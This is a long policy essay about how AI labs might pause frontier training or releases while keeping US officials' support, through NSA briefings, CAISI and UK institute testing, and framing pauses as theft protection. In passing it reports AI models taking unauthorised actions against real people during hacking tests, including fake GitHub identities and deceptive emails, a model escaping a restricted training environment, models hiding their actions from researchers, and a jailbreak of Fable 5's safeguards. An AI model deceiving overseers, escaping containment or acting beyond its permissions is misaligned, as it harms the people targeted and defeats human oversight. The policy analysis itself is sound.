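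Secrecy seriously harms a pause in particular, because rivals cannot match a halt they don't know about and outsiders cannot check that it is real. Google's research had been at a standstill since November, but nobody reported this until December 6. To limit the damage, the lab could agree to keep the evidence secret for as long as the agency likes, but tell officials at the outset what date it will announce the halt.

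The agency may also prefer a narrower halt, because it worries most about threats to security. If a lab reports that a model is good at code-breaking and also hard to control, the agency may ask it to stop work on code-breaking and continue the rest. There is no sign that this happened in 2026, since the labs do not seem to have offered a wider halt in these talks. But once a lab has agreed to stop the work that frightens officials, they may consider the matter closed and see any further halt as self-indulgent.

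Officials may want the dangerous capability for themselves, which is the most awkward risk of briefing them. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering a requirement that it get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking. One defensible reason is that an agency can't warn others about a weakness it hasn't seen. But the NSA also breaks codes, so a lab that paused because it thought a capability too dangerous to develop might end up giving the results to an agency with strong reasons to use them.

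The NSA may also require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and limit what commercial users can do with models in this area. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Labs with many foreign researchers would have to seek exemptions or restrict the work to American staff. The proposals would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of encryption. Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

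The labs may also have lost control over when the pause ends. None of the accounts mentions a condition for restarting the cryptography research. By December 6, Anthropic's hold had lasted nearly two months, longer than the six-week delay it chose for its next pretraining run. A lab that wants to decide when to resume should propose its own condition at the first meeting, before the agency suggests one.

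Support from one agency does not bind the rest of the government. The Department of Defense has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, yet the NSA, which is part of the department, was relying on the company's reports. The Commerce Department has historically been the agency that guards against the spread of American cryptographic technology, so it could contest the NSA's role. An intelligence official who privately agrees with a pause may be unable to defend it if the president publicly attacks it.

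The labs did not face this problem in December because the White House backed their cooperation. A lab planning its own halt should not assume that the NSA will pass the message on to the White House. It should brief both, and ask in advance whether anyone at the White House is willing to support the decision by name. Briefing more people makes a leak more likely, but the lab would at least learn of any serious opposition while it could still respond in private.

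## Can government testers make the case for a pause?

Officials who receive a private briefing still have to decide whether to believe it. A lab can make that decision easier by giving its evidence to a government tester such as CAISI and letting the tester report the danger.

US agencies already examine unreleased models, and in June 2026 the administration restricted two prominent ones. But the testing focuses on hacking and happens late in a model's development, and the public rarely sees the results. A lab could use the testing to support holding back a release, but it would be much less useful in supporting a halt to training.

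### Why the messenger matters

An official may suspect that a lab exaggerates the danger of its models to get publicity, or to bring about rules that suit it better than its competitors. David Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of such "regulatory capture", according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone who agrees with him will probably see a pause as another attempt to do this, however good the evidence. A government tester has no models to sell, so its findings are harder to dismiss. An official can also use them to defend the pause without the risk of vouching for a company.

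In June, officials gave more weight to another company's warning than to Anthropic's own account of its model. Amazon's researchers had got Anthropic's newly released model, Fable 5, to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Dario Amodei told officials the flaw was narrow. Sacks called the source of the warning a "highly credible" partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, and the Commerce Department restricted the model within about a day.

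Anthropic was defending a product in that case, so officials had an obvious reason to discount its opinion. A lab that asks for a pause is giving up revenue, which should make it more believable. But someone who suspects regulatory capture can still argue that the lab is giving up revenue now to get favourable rules later.

### What CAISI receives and what it publishes

CAISI, the government's civilian tester, is the natural place for a lab to take evidence for a pause. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

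NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the most detail on how this works. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so testers can see what the underlying model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which suits evidence too dangerous to publish. CAISI focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

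It does all this with very little money and no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, and a government loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days after he started, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The administration has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the old name is still common.

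The biggest problem for a pausing lab is that CAISI has largely stopped publishing. In June, officials told it to suspend public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News described the suspension as still in place in November.

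There has been at least one exception, July's assessment of Kimi K3, which showed the Chinese model trailing American ones. A lab should not assume that officials would be as willing to publish evidence that an American model is dangerous.

### Whether a British finding would count in Washington

Britain's AI Security Institute is considerably larger than CAISI. ABC News and Transformer compare the two budgets differently, but both comparisons imply that the British institute has roughly $80–90 million a year. Transformer also reports that it has more than three times as many staff. Like CAISI, it cannot order a lab to do anything, but its results become public because labs include them in the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

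The institute has also disclosed results that embarrassed everyone involved, including itself. During hacking tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. This was one of the incidents that preceded Anthropic's halt to some training that summer, so a British government test has already contributed to a pause.

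US officials are likely to take a British finding more seriously if it reaches them through intelligence agencies. The institute's interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which works closely with the NSA. The two countries also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which warned in June that frontier AI could speed up cyberattacks and cyber defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publicly backed the cryptography findings in December.

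But none of these reports describes a US official restricting a model or defending a pause because of a British test. An official could dismiss such a test by saying that Britain worries about safety because it has no leading lab to lose. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, made a similar criticism in June, when he said British regulators put safety ahead of building competitive AI. I would therefore use the British institute to replicate a result, and ask CAISI or the NSA to present it in Washington.

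### The NSA and the unpublished framework

The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA a formal role in testing. It calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and lets the NSA's director decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

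The White House discussed the resulting framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4 but has not published it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Defenders of keeping it private cite national security and say the document will keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that the benchmark itself may need to be secret but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

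In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, on secret safety measures, Tucker (2026) reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" and that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. So at least some companies already treat cooperation on safety as a way to protect their government business.

Nolan's sources described some of the framework's terms. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though nobody has clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies review the models and want them as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the models stay in a high-security environment, and the lab's employees have limited access to them.

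This last rule could make the review itself a short pause. A lab's researchers would have little use of their newest model for up to 30 days, which is longer than OpenAI's two-week training halt in the summer. Officials could hardly call this pause a gift to China when their own framework requires it. The lab could still train other models in the meantime, so the review would slow it down much less than a halt to all training.

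The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). According to VandeHei, the agency already scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He doesn't name them or say that the NSA made those decisions, and his count may include the two restrictions already known from June.

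The White House has described its role differently. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 widely in July, an official denied that the government had approved it and said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The two accounts could both be true if officials made requests that were formally voluntary but that no lab felt able to refuse.

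If VandeHei is right, the administration is less hostile to caution than it sounds in speeches, which should encourage a lab that wants to hold back a model. But a secret rejection gives the lab little protection, because customers, investors and most officials would see only that the lab had not released its model, and would probably blame the lab.

### From a lab's finding to an official decision

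Ideally, a lab would find a danger in its own tests, a government team would reproduce it, the agency would reach a conclusion, and officials would then support the pause. None of these accounts describes a case that followed this sequence. The Fable 5 dispute is the best-documented example of how a finding passes between a lab and government, and most of the steps happened in the wrong order.

| Step | Fable 5 in June 2026 | Risk for a lab that wants to pause |
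|---|---|---|
| Internal result | Anthropic judged Amazon's finding minor | Officials may read the same result differently |
| Replication | CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the restriction | The test may stall for lack of time, staff or access |
| Agency's conclusion | CAISI's work apparently had little influence | Superiors may reword it or keep it secret |
| Official decision | The Commerce Department acted within about a day | Officials may decide before the testers finish, or restrict something else |

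Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on Thursday, June 11. He contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Several calls with Amodei followed. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model, while Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

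By Friday evening the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5. The ban covered some of Anthropic's employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI's head held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the decision.

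By Anthropic's account, the technical case for the restriction looks fairly weak. Anthropic's review found that less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, according to SecurityBrief US. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it also wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which officials had considered too weak to leave in use.

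Outsiders can't check this, because CAISI has not published its results and the praise reached the public through the company that benefited from it. A lab that announces a pause would have the same difficulty, because the public would have to trust the lab's account of the tester's verdict if no one else could describe it.

Officials also described the finding differently from Amazon, which had reported a way around some safeguards. When the restrictions ended on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). AI researchers mean something different by that word, so a lab that reports a misalignment problem should expect some officials to think it is about loyalty to the United States.

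Testing had a clearer role in the release of GPT-5.6. Two White House offices raised concerns, and the administration asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved customers so that intelligence agencies could look for threats first, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of government to test and approve the model, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on July 9, about two weeks after the limited release.

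In both cases officials were worried at first, and the testing helped to reassure them. A pausing lab needs testing to do the opposite and persuade officials who want the work to continue to support a halt. Neither case provides much evidence on whether testing can do this.

The Fable case also gives labs a reason not to share evidence at all. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that the restriction could discourage labs from being open with the government. If a lab reports that its next model is dangerous, officials might restrict the one it is already selling.

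### What the testers could miss

Government testers know much more about hacking than about misalignment. The executive order's benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that deceives its own researchers but is not especially good at hacking might never qualify for review. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over unauthorised behaviour, and a hacking benchmark would probably not have supported that decision.

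Government testers have some of what they need to make the case for a pause. In the summer, CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. The British institute's hacking tests also exposed a serious problem that nobody was looking for, when models began to target real systems. But its researchers still don't fully understand why this happened. They had also given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so a sceptical official could blame the test.

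A lab can help by expressing its concern as a test that others can repeat. An agency would find it difficult to confirm in a month that "the model is deceptive". But if the lab supplies a task, the model's instructions and the number of runs out of 200 in which the model concealed what it had done, CAISI can run the same task and make its own count.

Capacity is a harder problem to solve. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the strongest models in tests, while Transformer credits CAISI with some of the best technical talent in Washington. Even with that talent, CAISI may be too small to investigate a difficult claim quickly. The lab could lend it engineers and computing power, but the result would look less independent the more the lab contributed. The lab would do better to supply equipment and explanations and let the agency choose the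 tests.

The testers also answer to politicians. ABC News reported in November that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House. An earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), described a plan to move three senior staff there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear findings could be altered or muted to please the industry. Others think CAISI might gain influence and perhaps money.

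If government testers issued a warning that supported a lab's pause, the White House would find it awkward to dismiss people who report to it, but it could easily keep the warning from getting out. It can also limit what testers see. DiMolfetta reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits. Working for the government doesn't remove all suspicion either. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer.

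Finally, the tests come too late to help with some pauses. A framework for testing nearly finished models is of little use to a lab that wants to stop halfway through training. OpenAI's September halt followed an incident inside a training environment, when there was no finished model to submit.

Government evaluators who worked inside labs could fill this gap. They could read the logs from a training run, watch how staff use a new model and confirm within hours that something had gone wrong. They could also check that a halt was real, which outsiders currently can't do. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI show how useful outside review can be. But CAISI would struggle to staff several labs at once, and evaluators who spend years among a lab's employees may come to share their outlook. Rotating them between labs would reduce that risk.

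### What to promise before the test

A lab should decide how it will respond to government testers' findings before it sees them. Otherwise officials will suspect, perhaps correctly, that it accepts only the results it likes.

If the testers reach an adverse verdict, the lab should stop the work it named in advance and restart only after the same testers have repeated the test on a corrected model. It should promise this for every model above a stated level of ability, including those it wants to sell. A lab that submits only the models it already plans to hold back is using the government to lend authority to a decision it has already made.

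A reassuring test result is harder for the lab to handle. Suppose a lab halts a release because its tests suggest that the model can attack power stations and that it sometimes hides its actions from researchers. CAISI fails to reproduce the attacks and does not test for concealment. Officials may then hear that the government has cleared the model and the company still refuses to release it. That would leave the lab worse off than if it had never asked for a test.

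The lab can avoid some of this by separating its reasons for the pause beforehand. It could agree that if CAISI, with full access, can't reproduce the attacks within 30 days, it will either drop the first reason or publish its grounds for disagreeing. It would continue the pause for the second reason until someone had tested that too. The lab would risk dropping a valid reason, because the testers might have missed the attacks. But if no result could change the lab's mind, officials have little reason to spend a month testing its model.

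The lab and the agency should also agree in writing on what each may say in public. An agency that can't release a report may still be willing to confirm in one sentence that it reproduced the finding. If it refuses, the lab should keep the right to disclose that it submitted the model, when it did so and what the lab's own tests found.

Labs should be careful about quoting favourable verdicts from government testers in the meantime. Anthropic cited CAISI's favourable assessment of its safeguards when it re-released Fable 5, and would now find it awkward to argue that a reassuring result from the same testers should be discounted.

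## Does it persuade officials to present a pause as protection against foreign theft?

An official may accept that a model is dangerous and still think that waiting is too risky for the country. A lab could reply that haste endangers the American lead, because foreign rivals can copy anything a lab has built but not yet secured.

It is unclear whether presenting a pause as protection against foreign theft persuades officials. Anthropic came closest to trying it in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining partly to protect its model weights. Reports of that delay quote no officials supporting or opposing it. The argument holds only if the lead is fairly long and theft is fairly likely. It also gives officials a reason to take the decision away from the lab.

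### From theft to a pause

A lab could put its case to an official like this:

1. Rivals can copy an American model by stealing its weights or distilling its outputs.
2. A stronger model is worth more to whoever copies it.
3. If a lab builds a stronger model before it can protect it, the country's lead may shrink.
4. Waiting until the protection is ready may therefore preserve the lead.

US officials already believe that foreign companies are taking American AI capabilities. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Sources disagree about how much distillation helped these companies. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US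 official said Washington attributes the narrowing gap mainly to distillation, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The advisory is less useful to a pausing lab than it looks, because different pauses protect against different kinds of copying. Holding back a release prevents distillation, since outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, but a spy could still steal the weights from the lab's servers. Delaying pretraining means there are no new weights to steal yet, but outsiders can still distil the models already on sale. The agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, and delaying pretraining does little to stop that in the short run.

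Theft of weights may matter more as distillation gets harder. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the Anthropic delay, thought American labs had made distillation much more difficult and that Chinese companies were falling behind as a result. He suspected that this strengthened the political case for guarding the weights. This is speculation, but a rival that can no longer easily copy a model through distillation does have more reason to try stealing its weights.

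The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a broader version of the argument that does not depend on better security. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that slowing American labs would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

But Lifland and colleagues had in mind government rules covering all American companies. If only one lab pauses, Chinese developers can copy the others.

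### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that a single American lab leads its best Chinese rival by L months, and that theft would wipe out this lead. If the lab carries on, the chance of theft is p and the expected lead is (1 − p)L. If it pauses for d months to improve its security, the chance of theft falls to q but the lead shrinks to L − d, so the expected lead is (1 − q)(L − d).

Suppose a six-week pause (d = 1.5 months) cuts the chance of theft from p = 30% to q = 10%. If the lab's lead is nine months, pausing is slightly better, with an expected lead of 6.75 months against 6.3 without a pause, but if the lead is three months, pausing is clearly worse, at 1.35 months against 2.1. The two choices are equal when the lead is L = (1 − q)d / (p − q), or 6.75 months in this example.

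Published estimates of the real lead fall on both sides of that figure. Sebastian Raschka's estimate of 93 days is far below it, and Epoch AI's estimate of 6–7 months for hacking ability is about level with it. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. A lab and an official could therefore agree about the risk of theft but disagree about the pause because they measure the lead differently.

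A six-week pause uses up half of a three-month lead, which is what the pause is supposed to protect. Even if the pause made theft impossible, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of theft without it were above 50%.

The result also depends heavily on how much a thief gains. Someone with stolen weights still needs chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it, and China has far less AI computing power than the US. If theft destroyed only half the lead, the break-even point would rise to more than 14 months, which is longer than any of these estimates.

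The AI Futures Project's point, by contrast, favors a pause. If half of China's progress came from copying American models, a pause of 1.5 months would shorten the lead by only 0.75 months. The break-even point would then fall to about 3.4 months, not far above Raschka's figure. An official who takes the September advisory seriously should therefore expect a pause to reduce the lead by less.

Now suppose there is a second American lab, as good as the first, that keeps training. It keeps the country's lead at L, but a thief now has two targets. Suppose also that each lab faces an independent 30% chance of theft, and that a theft from either would wipe out the lead.

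| Situation | Expected lead if L is 9 months | Expected lead if L is 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| One lab, which carries on | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| One lab, which pauses | 6.75 | 1.35 |
| Two labs, both carry on | 4.41 | 1.47 |
| Two labs, one pauses | 5.67 | 1.89 |

If a rival lab keeps working, the pause in this example does not hurt the country, and it helps even when the lead is short. But it protects less, lowering the overall chance of theft by 14 percentage points, from 51% to 37%, compared with 20 points when there was only one lab. The reduction could be even smaller, because spies who can break into one lab can probably break into another. If they would always succeed at both or at neither, the pause would not reduce the chance of theft at all, since they could take what they wanted from the rival.

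The theft argument should reassure an official that a pause does not harm the country, but it does not show that the pausing lab deserves a contract. The country keeps its lead because the rival kept training, which gives the official a new reason to support the rival.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in the essay that also set out his legislative proposals. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, his two main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment".

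Amodei mentions China in that passage only to show how much Anthropic is giving up, since six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race. He does not argue that the delay protects the American lead. Anthropic supplied the main premise of the theft argument, that the weights are insecure, and left officials to work out the rest.

The delay may lose more progress than its length suggests. Ortutay reported an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, six weeks of work now produces about as much improvement as three months did a year ago.

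According to Rojas, Anthropic had also already reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment and security indefinitely, and is now moving over 100 more. They come from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams, which do the most to advance the frontier. Anthropic apparently began strengthening its security well before this. Fortune (2026) reported in September that about 150 product engineers had moved to security work since April, and that the company had blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Blocking that traffic makes it harder for a thief to send model weights out of the clusters.

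Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, describes the work planned for the delay. Most of that work would help protect against theft, and some would also help protect against a model that misbehaves.

| Planned work | Effect on theft | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing vulnerabilities | Gives thieves fewer ways in | Gives a misbehaving model fewer ways out |
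| Highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models | Limits who can reach the weights | Helps contain a model that tries to escape |
| Replacing outside software with Anthropic's own | Removes a place to hide malicious code | Little |
| Cleaning pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments | Little | Removes material and rewards that teach bad behaviour |

Anthropic did not pause smaller-scale internal research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. This limits the harm to competitiveness, but the research can also produce new training methods that could be stolen. Such methods can be as valuable to a rival as a set of weights, and a researcher can memorize them and take them elsewhere.

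Amodei promised to extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. He also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Neither statement mentions foreign theft.

Amodei's opposition to a general halt should reassure an official worried about China, since he accepts that the race matters before he asks for time. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he has also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and officials can quote that back at him if the six weeks become six months.

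The essay described three separate decisions: Anthropic had delayed training a new model, paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests), and limited the internal use of one model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) conflated these and reported that the company was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. A security official who read that would think Anthropic was withholding a finished model, when it had not begun to train the model it was delaying. A lab that relies on the theft argument needs to say precisely what it has stopped, because an official cannot otherwise tell which kind of copying the pause prevents.

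### How officials, investors and critics responded

Officials seem to have paid more attention to Amodei's proposed laws than to the delay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", but he was attacking the legislation. He could hardly object to the delay after telling the labs in September that they were free to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) treated that remark as exposing an empty promise, but Anthropic then slowed down.

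*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Johnson, Rojas, Ortutay and Lotz, 2026) covers the delay but quotes no official's reaction to it. Five days after the announcement, the White House shared OpenAI and Anthropic's statement on cryptography, so it was evidently still willing to be seen working with Anthropic. But it is too early to know whether any agency will change suppliers.

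Officials may also have been tired of the subject. Warnings from technology leaders had met "political intransigence" in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that by late October lawmakers had come to see AI's leaders as a serious political liability. Such officials may ignore even a good new argument from a chief executive, so a lab might do better to have a respected security official make the case about theft.

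The politicians a lab would need to persuade are also changing. Johnson noted that the essay came less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters turned against AI and data centres. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had already promised to make AI regulation a priority. The new majority may need less persuading to accept a pause, and some of its members could find talk of a race with China off-putting.

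Investors did not appear worried about a backlash. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because Ortutay does not attribute the rise to the delay, and shares that have traded for only eleven days can move sharply for many reasons. Still, investors who expected the government to drop Anthropic would probably have sold. The rise may also have made the delay look less like a sacrifice.

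*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it once counted as its closest ally. Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A lab that talks mainly about Chinese spies could lose more support among these critics than it gains among officials.

### Why not secure the weights and speed up?

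An official who thinks every month matters in the competition with China could accept that theft is a serious danger and still conclude that the lab should improve its security while it keeps training. The official might offer to help, for example by lending security specialists from the NSA.

The lab's best answer is that the engineers who can secure a training cluster are often the ones who would otherwise be using it, which is why Anthropic took staff from its pretraining and reinforcement learning teams. The cluster also has to be secure before training starts, since a thief can copy a half-trained model. These are good reasons for a delay of weeks, but they become much less convincing once the cluster is ready, or if the government offers enough help to finish the work sooner. If a lab turned down that help because it wanted the time for something else, it would show that theft had never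 been its main concern.

Warnings about a race may also lead people to want both speed and caution. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. On average, people weakly agreed both that the US should invest more in military AI and that it should work with China to avoid the dangers of a race. Many saw no conflict between the two. People who had read about the risks of an arms race agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment.

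This suggests that mentioning a race doesn't necessarily destroy support for caution, but that people won't see the trade-off unless someone explains it. However, the participants were members of the public in 2018, and the questions weren't about pauses or theft. A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give congressional staff the same description of a six-week halt, with either theft or misalignment as the reason, and ask whether they would move a contract to a competitor.

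Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were more pessimistic, arguing in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the language of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and discourage careful public debate. A lab that uses this language to get a six-week pause may strengthen the belief that there is a race, which would make it harder to extend the pause.

### When officials take over the decision

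*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) sets out a theory of what happens when someone presents an issue as a matter of security. In this theory, a speaker first claims that something valuable, such as a state, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can justify emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The book calls this process securitisation and generally treats it as something to avoid, because it removes an issue from normal debate.

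A lab that warns officials about foreign theft is attempting securitisation. It presents the American lead as under threat and hopes officials will accept the pause as the emergency measure. But the government has much more authority than a company to decide what national security requires, and it may prefer a different measure. Once officials accept that the lead is under threat, anything else that shortens it will also look like a threat to them, including a longer pause. The theory describes a pattern but can't be used to predict how often officials will behave this way. The cryptography findings fit it reasonably well, since officials who accepted the danger went on to consider security clearances and a first look at future results.

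The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case of officials taking over a decision about an AI model. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government cited national security. Officials were responding to Amazon's warning about Fable 5's safeguards and feared what foreigners might do with a model Anthropic was selling. Neither a pause nor an argument about stolen weights prompted the order, so it does not show that a lab invites officials to take over its decisions by talking about theft.

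Amazon's warning is enough to explain the order, and nothing in these accounts links the order to the essay Amodei had just published. On June 10, two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his view that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed". Amodei wanted decisions to follow rigorous testing and auditing, but the government used a power it already had, before its own testers could settle the matter.

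The June order shows what such a takeover could look like for a lab that had paused. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, and the order applied to some of Anthropic's own employees. If officials responded to a warning about theft in the same way, they could shut foreign researchers out of the alignment and security work planned for the pause. The pause would then take longer and achieve less. The lab might also be unable to end the pause, just as Anthropic could not lift the June restrictions itself.

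A lab that says its weights are not yet safe also gives an agency with secrets to protect a reason to buy from a competitor whose security it trusts more. If the agency switched, the lab would have caused the backlash it was trying to prevent, though officials would cite security rather than competitiveness. The lab can reduce this risk by making clear that the new defences are for a more powerful future model, and by showing that the defences around models already in government use are adequate, if they are.

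### Whose interests the argument serves

Anthropic's critics had questioned its motives well before the delay. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was arguing for a slower pace while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself. Noah (2026) supported regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

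Amodei has answered the general charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, for example by exempting firms with low revenue or low spending on training (Fortune, August 2026).

This answer is less convincing for theft. A small American company may benefit from an exemption, but the companies that distil Claude are Anthropic's commercial competitors, and some of them give away their weights. Anthropic would make more money if they stopped, whether or not that made anyone safer. Officials are right to be a little suspicious when a company describes its commercial problem as a national emergency.

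The argument can be right even if the lab benefits from it, but the lab can make its motives easier to believe by sharing its security methods with other American labs at no charge. The lab would give up an advantage over its domestic competitors, and it would address the main weakness in the two-lab example, where a thief can steal from the lab that did not pause.

### If misalignment is the real concern

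The most serious problem arises when a lab pauses because it does not trust its own model but tells officials it is pausing to prevent theft. Officials will then expect training to restart once the weights are secure. If the lab still can't control the model, it must either restart anyway or give a reason it had not mentioned before. Anyone who already suspected the lab of exaggerating will feel vindicated.

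Better security helps with some forms of misalignment. Measures that keep spies out of a cluster can also stop a model from escaping, and OpenAI's September halt followed an escape from a restricted training environment. But security doesn't stop a model from deceiving the researchers who work with it, or from behaving badly after its release. Strict secrecy could even make the problem worse if it kept out independent evaluators. Johnson reported that Anthropic has given outside organisations including METR "employee-like access", but a security official may see every such visitor as another possible leak.

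The theft argument is also hard to combine with a call for cooperation between the US and China. In his earlier essay, Amodei asked the US to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while maintaining export controls, and in his November essay he praised the White House for steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Rivals can negotiate while they spy on each other, as the US and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, but a lab that spends a year telling officials that China is mainly a thief will have a harder time asking them to trust a Chinese promise to slow down.

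Anthropic avoided the worst of this by naming alignment alongside security from the start. It said publicly that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied, but not what would count as enough progress on either. A lab in its position could set two conditions for restarting, that outside specialists have failed to break into the new cluster and that the current model has passed a fixed set of tests for deception and unauthorised actions. An official who cares only about China could support the first condition, and would know from the start that meeting it alone would not end the pause.

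## Does continuing defence work keep a lab's contracts?

Briefings, test results and warnings about theft work only if they persuade officials. A lab could also keep supplying the models that military and intelligence agencies already use, giving officials a practical reason not to punish it.

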